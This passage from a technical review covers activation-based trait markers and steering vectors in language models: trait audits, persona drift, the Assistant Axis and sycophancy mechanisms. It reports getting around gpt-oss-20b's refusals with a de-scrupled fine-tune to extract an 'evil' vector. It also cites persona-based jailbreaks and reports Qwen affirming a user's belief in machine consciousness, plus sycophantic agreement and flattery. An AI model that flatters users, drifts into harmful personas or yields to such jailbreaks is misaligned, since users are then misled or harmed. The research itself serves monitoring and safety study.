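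Liu and colleagues built the flexible vector from the training text's written reasons for preferring each option, and the apathetic vector from its final answers. Across the 20 patterns, directions from reasons and directions from answers were only weakly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.37. In the grocery case, a sparse autoencoder helped explain the difference. The direction from reasons pointed along a feature that is active on text about improvising, and the direction from answers along one that is active on dismissive remarks such as "I don't care". This is a concern for persona vectors, which come from final replies, but the problem may be less severe for them because Liu and colleagues' contrasts differ from the prompts usually used to build persona vectors.

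Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at many points during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of that phase. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining, yet they still steered the finished chat model. A similarity of 0.3 is far from chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, but it leaves most of the direction unaccounted for. Quite different vectors can evidently steer the same behavior, so a successful steering test cannot show that one of them is *the* direction for the trait.

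### An audit of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* audits 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Nineteen of the traits are general, including evil, sycophancy and the Big Five. Seventeen concern how a clinician treats a patient, eight concern how a teacher treats young children, and nine concern how a software agent handles tasks. For each trait, the audit steers the model at six strengths, starting from zero, and a judge scores the replies from 0 to 100.

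The label then depends on two numbers. The baseline is the average score without steering, and the gain is the average rise in score at the greatest steering strength. A trait is *natural* if the model already shows it, with a baseline of at least 70 and a gain of at most 10. It is *steerable* if the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at least 10. It is *intractable* if both are low or if the procedure can't produce a usable vector.

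| Group | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent tasks (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The models agreed closely except on general traits, where gpt-oss-20b had more traits at both extremes. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination in Qwen3-8B, and hyperbole, sycophancy and excessive validation in gpt-oss-20b. The audit's explanation is that training makes desirable behavior the default and leaves other styles available to be amplified. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six natural ones. The match is close, but it rests on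 one person's judgment.

The labels are limited evidence about the models' internals. A trait with a baseline of 92 can gain at most 8 points, so it can never qualify as steerable, however well its vector works. In Feng and colleagues' test of a "calm" vector, the model scored 96.1 for calmness at baseline, and adding the vector barely changed the score, so the audit would label the trait natural. But subtracting the vector cut the score to 54.8. The audit didn't subtract its vectors systematically, so it can't tell which natural traits have vectors that work.

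The audit also offers a screen that needs no steering and uses less compute than the full procedure, which takes roughly ten hours of GPU time per trait. The screen classifies a trait as natural if its baseline score is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to produce examples, and steerable otherwise. It agreed with the full procedure on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b, so most of the sorting comes from an ordinary behavioral score.

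Moving the baseline cutoff between 65 and 75 changed no labels, but moving the gain cutoff between 5 and 15 changed as many as ten per model. One trait, optimism in gpt-oss-20b, had a baseline of 76 and a gain of 10.3. The published rules don't cover that combination, and the audit counted the trait as steerable. More seriously, gpt-oss-20b also served as the judge, so it graded its own replies. The audit compared it with another judge on three traits in a third model and found similar patterns. That gives some support for the judge's general reliability but doesn't show whether it favors its own replies. The audit also had no random-vector controls, so some of the gains may come from disrupting the model.

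The vectors' contribution is clearer when the audit combines them. It steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the 19 general traits, 171 pairs in all. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both fell by more than 20 points compared with steering on each alone. All 40 collapses involved two traits that could be steered individually. Two vectors at full strength push the activations further from their normal range than one does, so some of the collapses may come from overload rather than conflict between the traits.

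### Recovering a vector for "evil"

In the audit, no marker for evil could be built for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to produce evil replies when the system prompt contained the word "evil". This left one side of the subtraction without examples. None of the general traits was intractable in Qwen3-8B.

To get around the refusals, the audit used a publicly available version of gpt-oss-20b that someone had fine-tuned to put completing requests ahead of honesty and consent. This version gave usable replies, which averaged 56 on the judge's scale for evil prompts and 4 for the opposite prompts. The audit computed a vector from these replies and added it to the original model, whose evil score rose as high as 62 at layer 14. The standard deviation was 44, so many replies probably scored near one end of the scale or the other.

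This is good evidence that failing to extract a vector for a disposition doesn't show that a model lacks it. The extraction procedure only works if the model will act out the trait on request, and safety training teaches it not to. A developer who audited gpt-oss-20b in the usual way would have found no marker for evil and might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the disposition.

It is weaker evidence about what the vector represents. Both sets of replies came from the fine-tuned version, so its general lack of scruples should largely cancel in the subtraction. But the fine-tuning may have changed how that version plays a villain, and without a random-vector control it is hard to say how much of the effect is specific to evil. The audit does not claim to have found a unique direction for harmfulness, and it reports that the original model sometimes still refused under steering.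 In those cases, the model recognized in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course. A marker score taken early in such a reply could be high even though the final answer was harmless.

A trait vector taken from one model doesn't always work in a related model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took vectors for evil from two models during pretraining, before any safety training, and added them to the finished chat models. Even very early vectors had an effect in OLMo-3, but in Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining did almost nothing.

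## Testing whether a marker holds across situations

A trait vector that steers dialogue, narration and description can still rank models inconsistently. For example, one model may look more flattering than another on poems but less flattering on medical questions. To check for this, a researcher runs many variants of a model through the same large set of scenarios, scores every reply with the same marker, and looks at whether the variants that score high in some scenarios also score high in the others.

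### Many variants, many scenarios

Suppose a developer has a marker for flattery and three variants of one model, each fine-tuned differently. The scores below are invented, and each is an average over many replies to users who want feedback on their writing.

| Variant | Recipe | Novel | Tax plan | Wedding speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
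| C | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The 12 scores average 6, and their squared differences from that average add up to 68. Replacing each score with its scenario's average gives a sum of 60, and replacing each with its variant's average gives 8. So the scenarios explain 88% of the variation. Even so, B scores above C and C above A in every scenario, and a wedding speech raises every variant's score by the same amount. A critic in Mischel's tradition might overlook this consistent order and conclude from the 88% that the variants hardly differ in character.

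If we swap A's and B's scores for the tax plan and the wedding speech, A scores 2, 6, 6 and 10, and B scores 4, 8, 4 and 8. All three variants now average 6, so the trait difference between them disappears. Scenarios still explain 60 units, variants explain none, and the other 8 come from the interaction, meaning differences between variants that depend on the scenario. An audit that compared only averages would find no difference between the variants, although B flatters novelists more than A does and A flatters people who write tax plans more than B does.

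If those differences recur every time the researcher repeats the test, they are the kind of stable response pattern that Mischel and Shoda counted as personality; otherwise, they are noise. Telling the two apart requires repeated measurements in each cell. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) did this for people, using their repeated answers to the same questions. After subtracting each question's average, 61.2% of the remaining variation was stable and 38.8% was noise.

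The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how much of the variation in the variants' averages would carry over to new scenarios. To compute it, divide the variants' share of the squared variation by its degrees of freedom (here 3 − 1 = 2) and the interaction's share by its own (2 × 3 = 6). Then divide the second result by the first and subtract that ratio from 1. Suppose A and B swap places only for the wedding speech. Their averages are then 5.5 and 6.5, so B still appears to flatter more. But the variants account for 2 units of the squared variation and the interaction for 6, so G = 1 − (6/6)/(2/2) = 0, and these data give no reason to expect B to lead on new scenarios.

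If the same pattern holds over 40 scenarios, with B ahead of A in 30 and behind in 10, G rises to 0.92. Epstein made the same argument about averaging over occasions. With only a few scenarios, researchers can easily mistake a quirk of one scenario for a trait.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of scenario. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to seven language models that scored the same texts. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between the texts. Researchers who validate a marker against a single judge model's ratings should therefore try another judge before attributing a mismatch to the marker.

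### Why the variants should share a base model

The table only makes sense if a score of 6 means the same thing in every row. This isn't true for separately trained models, because each has its own internal coordinates. Suppose model X's flattery marker is (0.8, 0.6) and one of its flattering replies has the activation (5, 0), which scores 4. Model Y behaves identically but stores its two numbers in the opposite order, so the same reply has the activation (0, 5) and scores 3 on X's marker. Real models also differ in how many numbers an activation contains and how large those numbers are.

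Researchers can fit a map from one model's activations to another's. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), steering vectors translated this way worked in models with different embedding sizes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which covers models from three families, probes kept most of their performance when moved between models, while difference-in-means directions kept less of their steering effect in most pairs.

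These results show that a direction can still work after being mapped from one model to another, but comparing trait levels between models is harder. A researcher would usually fit the map by matching the two models' activations on the same texts. If the map includes a constant term, that term will absorb any constant difference between the models. If one model flatters slightly more than the other on every text, the fit could therefore erase the difference that the researcher wanted to measure.

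Variants of one base model mostly avoid this, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. It is still worth extracting the marker separately in each variant and checking that the directions align. Variants that differ only in their system prompts share every weight, so they have the same scale, but the prompt that defines each variant is also part of the situation.

### New wording, new topics

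Rewording the prompt is the mildest change of situation. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses persona vectors to score personality and reports that the scores are much more stable across equivalent prompts than those from earlier methods. This stability is useful, but a marker that returned the same number for every model would also be perfectly stable, so a stability test also has to show that the marker separates model variants that really differ.

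Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, sorted questions about the Big Five traits into 30 topics and prompted two open 8-billion-parameter models to show each trait or its opposite. For each topic, they looked for neurons (single units inside a layer) whose chance of being active differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two prompts. The neurons they found for a given trait varied with the topic. In a plot of the results, the largest distance between two topics within a trait was about as big as the distance between different traits.

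The comparison suggests that the neurons behind extraversion could differ between topics as much as extraversion differs from neuroticism, but it favors this conclusion by using the largest gap among 30 topics. The plotted points also reflect how often each neuron was active, not how much the trait prompt changed its activity, so some of the distance may come from the topics' subject matter. Wei and colleagues found that questions on the same topic formed tidy clusters, but their method picks out the axes that best separate the labeled topics, so some clustering was likely.

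Their steering experiments suggest that topics matter less. Steering with neurons chosen to suit the topic produced an average trait rating of 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for an earlier neuron-based method. On a second benchmark, with questions spread evenly over the 30 topics, the ratings were 9.26 and 9.09. Matching the neurons to the situation helped only slightly, though ratings this close to the maximum left little room for a larger gain.

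### Steering five traits through new situations

Zhang and colleagues looked for single sparse autoencoder features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B that control a trait in varied situations. The 500 matched pairs per trait, described earlier, were spread evenly over the six facets of each Big Five trait. A feature became a candidate if it was active on at least 20% of the reactions on one side and on at least 80 more reactions there than on the other side.

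They then steered the model with each candidate feature at several strengths while it answered six open questions, one per facet, such as how it would behave if someone needed help. A language model, and then a psychologist, judged whether the answers stayed coherent and moved clearly from one pole of the trait to the other. A feature needed a positive verdict on only one of the six questions to pass.

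This rule is loose for a study of consistency, since a feature that works for one facet and fails for the other five would pass. Useless features can also pass by chance. If a judge wrongly approved one answer in ten (an invented rate) and the errors were independent, a useless feature would pass 47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues checked the language-model judge on 723 candidates. It kept 286, whereas three psychologists agreed on 138, and only 103 features were on both lists. The human review in the main procedure can catch false approvals, but it can't recover good features that the judge rejected.

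The main test used the advice questions mentioned earlier, which are separate from the matched pairs. A reply was valid if it was coherent and followed the instructions. The valid rate is the share of all replies that were valid, and the trait score is the share of valid replies with the high-trait choice.

| Trait | Score without steering | Steered up | Steered down | Valid rate: none / up / down |
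|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.705 | 0.785 | 0.628 | 0.960 / 0.942 / 0.994 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.870 | 0.904 | 0.829 | 0.958 / 0.961 / 0.985 |
| Extraversion | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.397 | 0.977 / 0.985 / 0.972 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.102 | 0.959 / 0.961 / 0.944 |
| Openness | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.516 | 0.959 / 0.951 / 0.947 |

Steering each of the five features up or down moved the score in the expected direction, and the model kept giving usable answers. The size of the effect varied widely, from a range of 0.34 for neuroticism to 0.03 for openness. Without a control that steers with random features, it is hard to tell whether the openness result is a real effect.

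The comparison with difference-in-means directions was mixed. For extraversion, adding the direction lowered the score to 0.295 and subtracting it lowered the score further, to 0.143, so the direction did not control the trait both ways. It moved the agreeableness score between 0.807 and 0.422 and the openness score between 0.614 and 0.352. Both ranges are much wider than the feature's, and at least 93% of replies were valid in each case. Zhang and colleagues applied each direction at the layer they had chosen for the feature and at one fixed strength, so a better-tuned comparison might have favored the difference-in-means direction more often.

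They also ran the steered model on a benchmark of social skills. Raising extraversion improved expressive skill from 0.447 to 0.521 and reduced detail management from 0.500 to 0.412, which resembles findings about extraverted people. Some of the changes rest on very few questions. As extraversion rose, artistic skill went from 0.462 to 0.615 to 0.769, which is 6, 8 and 10 out of 13. The neuroticism feature improved creative skill and social warmth, and they offer an explanation for this too. With so many abilities to choose from, it is not hard to find a plausible match to human psychology after seeing the results.

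The most important missing evidence is about what the features do without steering. Steering towards extraversion can change the advice in a hundred situations even if the feature is inactive in all of them during normal use. The matched pairs show that the features are active when the model reads a sentence about, say, an energetic karaoke singer, but not that they are active when the model itself chooses between an outgoing and a reserved option. To test this, a researcher would record the feature's activity on the advice questions without steering and check whether it is higher when the model picks the outgoing option.

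Selecting features by their steering effect can discard better markers. Zhang and colleagues rejected one conscientiousness feature at layer 23 because steering with it barely changed the model's answers. That feature was active on 88.4% of conscientious reactions and 9.6% of the opposite ones, a wider gap than that of the feature they kept (69.4% against 6.2%), so it might have been the better choice for monitoring. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports a consistent result. Among directions ranging from the plain difference in means to a version adjusted for how activations vary, the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for steering it, even when the side effects of steering were equal.

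The feature that Zhang and colleagues did keep for conscientiousness had 86% of its strongest activations on full stops. It was active on few of the full stops that end the opposite reactions, so it probably doesn't just detect punctuation. They reasonably interpret it as responding to the meaning of the clause just before the full stop. A monitor that averages activations over a whole reply would probably dilute a signal like this one, since it appears on very few tokens.

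### One preference probe, seven personas

Changing the persona while keeping the text the same tests more directly whether a marker's scores keep their meaning. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this for preferences, which are easier to measure than character traits because researchers can observe which option the model chooses. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a math problem and a short story, and recorded which one it did. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others. They trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the end of the task prompt.

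The probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 for topics missing from its training. Because harmful requests and dull topics have recognizable wording, a probe could do well by learning what tasks are about instead of how much the model prefers them. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a comparison probe on embeddings from a separate model, which encode what a text is about. This probe predicted utilities less well, especially on new topics.

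In a more convincing check, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography that came before the task, so that the character found AI talks either fascinating or painfully dull. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. In 36 of 40 such comparisons, the score for the task that matched the changed sentence changed the most.

Gilg and colleagues then prompted the same model to play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a villain named Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty. The villain's utilities correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant. If the probe had only learned what the assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated with the villain's utilities at about −0.15 or closer to zero, but they correlated at +0.24. The researchers repeated the test with every pairing of the seven personas, training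 on one and testing on another. In all 42 cases, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict.

The direction clearly captures something the personas share, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only 6% of the variation in the villain's preferences. Transfer between different personas averaged about 0.44. When neither persona was the assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 on average with the preferences of the persona used for training, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. A marker built on a model's default persona is therefore likely to give scores that lean towards that persona even after a prompt has changed the character.

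Probes transfer better when their training data is more varied. With the total held at 2,000 tasks, average transfer rose from 0.49 for probes trained on one persona to 0.71 for probes trained on four. Probes for different personas made related predictions even though they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09. This can happen when activations are correlated. For example, if a toy model has two activations that always rise and fall together, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rank replies identically, although their cosine similarity is 0. A low cosine similarity between two markers is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things.

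The relationship between the direction and behavior also changed with the persona. Raising one task's score and lowering the other's moved Gemma's choice of the favored task from about 1% to 99%, and from 5% to 95% on average across the six prompted personas. A random direction of the same size had no effect. In open-ended conversation, the same push made the villain more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the default assistant was. So a high score on this marker seems to mean roughly that the current character approves, and a monitor would need to know the character to tell whether the score is a good sign.

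The results were weaker when the persona came from training instead of a prompt. On eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to have particular characters, a probe from the ordinary model beat the comparison every time, including on a version that gives malicious advice that sounds helpful. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, transfer between the assistant and the sadist fell to −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other, so personas with the same base model evidently do not always share a scale. The cause of the difference between the Llama and Qwen results is unclear because the models and training data differ in several ways.

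Steering did not work in Qwen either, at least with the methods tried. An abstract on the ICML website, also titled *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, calls the preference representation "largely shared across personas", but the paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits these numbers better.

### Drift within a conversation

A model's persona can change in deployment without anyone asking for it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a marker for how close a model is to its default character in *The Assistant Axis*. They prompted three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role over up to 1,200 replies. The marker, called the Assistant Axis, is a model's average activation when it behaves normally minus the average over the roles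 it fully adopted.

The axis is close to the direction along which the roles vary most (cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer), so the distinction was not just a product of the subtraction. Because the models don't share coordinates, Lu and colleagues compared how each model's main direction sorted the roles, and the correlations were above 0.92 for every pair. However, Gemma's third most important direction had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models.

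To see how the score moves, researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The target models stayed in their normal range when they helped with coding and writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI, the score fell steadily for all three models, no matter which model played the user. In one conversation, a user whose family was worried claimed to have found signs of machine consciousness, and Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

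These averages suggest that the setting matters most, as in the invented table, and a regression supports this. The content of a user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the score of the model's next reply, but for only 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position. The evidence that the previous position matters little is indirect. Successive messages in a conversation tend to be alike, so the change between replies may be small and mostly noise whether or not the previous position matters. A regression that included both the latest message and the previous score would test this directly.

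The marker is moderately good at predicting whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns with different roles and questions, then followed each with harmful requests. The lower the first reply's score, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Replies near the assistant end of the scale very rarely led to harmful answers. Far from that end, the marker gives little indication of what kind of character has taken over. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives many more harmful answers. The marker is therefore better at detecting that the model has left its usual persona than at measuring evil.

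Lu and colleagues also used the axis to limit drift through activation capping. When an activation's score on the axis falls below a threshold, the method adds just enough of the axis direction to raise the score to the threshold. Capping several layers cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold partly based on results from those jailbreaks, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones. The method suits a marker that depends on the situation, because ordinary coding requests rarely trigger the correction.

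The reassuring result for coding may not hold in longer sessions. In *ContextEcho* (2026), 23 frontier models from 10 organizations worked as coding agents, and some drifted substantially, mainly in self-presentation and tone. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one stayed nearly flat in tests of up to 1,500 steps. Summarizing the earlier session to save space did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens mostly did. The benchmark measures behavior, while Lu and colleagues' coding result is about activations, so a model's tone might change while its score on the Assistant Axis stays normal. The disagreement could also come from differences in session length or in the models tested.

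All of this assumes that the marker keeps its meaning throughout a conversation, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that it sometimes doesn't. They studied activation directions for properties such as factuality. A statement that scored as factual at the start of a conversation could score as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Scores changed for information relevant to the conversation but stayed mostly the same for generic facts. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation.

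If a trait marker's score has fallen by turn 12 of a conversation, the model's disposition may have changed, or the direction may no longer track the disposition as it did at turn 1. A researcher can distinguish these by inserting replies whose trait level is already known, such as plainly flattering and plainly blunt ones, at several points in the conversation. If the marker still separates the two kinds of reply at turn 12, with scores close to those at turn 1, its scale has stayed the same and the fall probably reflects a change in disposition. The known replies should be about the subject of the conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues found that generic facts kept their scores even when facts relevant to the conversation did not.

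## One mechanism or several: the case of sycophancy

A marker can keep the same scale through a long conversation and still combine two separate dispositions, as in the earlier example of praise and agreement. Several research groups have asked whether real models have one sycophancy mechanism or several, and their answers differ, partly because they ran different tests.

### What each test can show

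The quickest test is to build one direction for each behavior and compute the cosine similarity. A value near 1 suggests a common signal, but it can also come from a cue that both sets of examples happen to contain, such as an apology. A value near 0 is weak evidence of separate signals, as the nearly perpendicular preference probes of Gilg and colleagues showed, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For directions A and B, it is

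AᵀΣB / √(AᵀΣA · BᵀΣB)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the activations varies and how far the numbers vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two marker scores over the test examples. Take two invented directions, (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their plain cosine similarity is −0.6, so they look opposed. But if the first number has a variance of 100, the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the corrected value is 96/104 = 0.92, and the two markers rank replies almost identically. In a study of probes for truthfulness, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another. Plain cosine similarity explained 56%.

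A transfer test trains a probe on one behavior and measures its AUROC on the other, without comparing their geometry. High transfer shows that both sets of examples contain something the probe relies on, but not what it is. If a model opens every capitulation with "You're right", a probe that detects this phrase will transfer perfectly from arithmetic to politics.

Failed transfer is ambiguous too. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, and the probes scored only about 0.55 on lies that the model told to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of case together did well on each, so they concluded that a general direction exists and that narrow training had missed it. That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose giving in on facts raises only the first of two activation values, and giving in on opinions raises only the second. The direction (1,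 1) then detects both, although the two signals are separate. Ying and colleagues also found that steering along narrow directions made the model favor correct answers more, whereas steering along the general direction slightly weakened that preference. A direction can evidently distinguish every kind of case well even if the model doesn't use it.

Cross-steering tests whether two behaviors share a cause by adding the direction for one and measuring the other. If the other behavior changes, the two may share a cause, but the direction may also mix the two behaviors, or adding it may have disrupted the model. If nothing changes, the other behavior may already have been at its minimum or maximum. Two signals can also be separate at the layer where the researcher adds them and then affect the same process a few layers later.

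Double dissociation combines two such results. The idea comes from the study of brain damage, and *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applied it to sycophancy. Suppose one patient can no longer recognize faces but reads normally. Reading may be the easier task, so that any damage would affect face recognition first. A second patient who recognizes faces but cannot read rules out that explanation. For a model, the equivalent is one intervention that changes praise but not agreement, and another that changes agreement but not praise. This is the strongest of the four results, but the two behaviors could still share most of their mechanism, as long as each also depends on a part that the other doesn't need.

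### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compares sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic, while agreeing with one who says 6 is genuine. Whether praise is deserved is a matter of opinion, so the researchers introduced the users as mathematics professors to make it clear that calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be insincere.

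A model may repeat a false claim because it lacks the relevant knowledge. A knowledge filter therefore kept only questions the model could answer when nobody had made a claim. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer, and the model had to give it in at least 80% of 50 attempts.

The researchers built nine datasets of this kind, covering simple arithmetic, which country a city is in, translations of Spanish words, negated versions of the city and translation sets, "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, general facts, and counterfactual claims. They inserted praise into some replies, varying the wording, and also inserted neutral remarks such as "a passable question" so that the praise direction would not detect just any comment about the user.

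They then took the activation at the end of each reply and computed a difference-in-means direction for each behavior, contrasting replies that showed it with all the others. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and their similarity fell to 0.07 at layer 25 before they partly realigned from layer 30 onward. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

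The early overlap showed up in a classification test on Llama 3.3 70B. In layers 5 to 20, the directions separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but misclassified 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine. In layers 65 to 80, they misclassified only 749.

To test whether the directions affect behavior, the researchers steered three models with each direction and measured how much each behavior changed. They called a layer selective if steering there changed the target behavior by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as any other behavior, counting side effects of less than one point as one point. The changes below are averages over all layers, in percentage points.

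| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
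| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The side effects are small, but for the two kinds of agreement they could hardly have been large. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. If both came from one tendency to agree, steering sycophantic agreement up should also raise genuine agreement, and steering genuine agreement down should also lower sycophantic agreement. The experiment could not have detected either effect, because genuine agreement was already at its maximum and sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

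The praise results don't have this problem, because praise steering could have raised sycophantic agreement much further but barely raised it in the Qwen models. The measure of praise was narrow, though. The researchers had the model complete the phrase "you are" and used a classifier to rate the adjective it chose.

### A simpler account of the two agreements

The change in cosine similarity also has an explanation that needs no separate mechanism for sycophancy. Suppose an invented model tracks only whether a reply agrees with the user (1 or 0) and whether the answer is true (t or 0). Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 0), genuine agreement (1, t), correct disagreement (0, t) and incorrect disagreement (0, 0). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives (2/3, −2t/3) for sycophantic agreement and (2/3, 2t/3) for genuine agreement. Their cosine similarity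 is

(1 − t²) / (1 + t²)

which is 0.99 when t is 0.07 and 0.07 when t is 0.93. A model with a single agreement signal and a growing sense of whether the answer is true would therefore produce the same fall, and the later realignment if the truth signal weakened again.

The same toy model predicts selective steering. Adding the sycophantic direction pushes toward agreeing and toward saying something false. These pushes reinforce each other when the user is wrong but cancel when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes. The researchers still got selective effects after removing the other behaviors' directions before steering, but the toy model also predicts this, because its two directions are perpendicular when t is 1.

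A researcher could distinguish between these accounts by building one direction for agreement regardless of truth and another for truth regardless of agreement, then checking whether the two together reproduce the sycophantic direction. If they do, sycophantic agreement is a combination of two general signals. The study does not determine how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

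In Llama 3.3 70B, the directions averaged an AUROC of 0.98 when read at the end of the reply but only 0.62 when read two tokens earlier. They mostly reflect properties of the finished reply, including whether its content was true.

Two outside benchmarks tested the directions on less tidy material. On 2,451 questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of replies before steering, so this rate had room to move either way. Steering along the sycophantic direction raised it to 52.7% or lowered it to 45.3%, while genuine agreement moved by at most 0.2 points. Steering along the genuine direction raised genuine agreement from 6.2% to 9.1%, while sycophantic agreement moved by at most 0.9 points. These results avoid the ceiling problem, but the effects are small, and the toy model also predicts them.

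In the other benchmark, SYCON-Bench, the user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering toward sycophancy made the model give in about a quarter of a turn sooner on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. The two directions differed less in how many times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 for sycophancy and 0.10 for the genuine direction. Neither direction affected praise.

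Single "sycophancy" vectors steer models successfully, which is possible even if praise and agreement are separate. According to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, a difference in means taken over mixed examples overlaps with every behavior in the mixture, so one vector can move both. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that praise and agreement have a common cause.

### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues divided sycophantic agreement differently. In the factual cases, the user makes a false claim, the model corrects it, the user objects and the model gives in. In the opinion cases, the model starts out neutral or disagrees, then adopts the user's view after the same kind of objection. GPT-5-mini wrote the first exchange of 3,000 conversations of each type, and the objection came from a list of ten phrases such as "That's not correct." Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B then wrote the final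 replies. GPT-5 labeled the replies, and the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 other conversations for each type and model. A human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample of 100.

For the transfer test, they trained one linear probe on activations from each type of conversation and a third on a mixture of the two.

| Model | Training cases | AUROC on factual cases | AUROC on opinion cases |
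|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on either type works well on the other. In Llama, the factual probe does little better than guessing on opinions. The mixed probe does well in both models, but it would do so whether the model had one signal or two, as the (1, 1) example showed.

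Baez and colleagues also built a steering vector for each type and varied its strength up and down. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. The table gives the largest change in the sycophancy rate that each vector produced, in percentage points.

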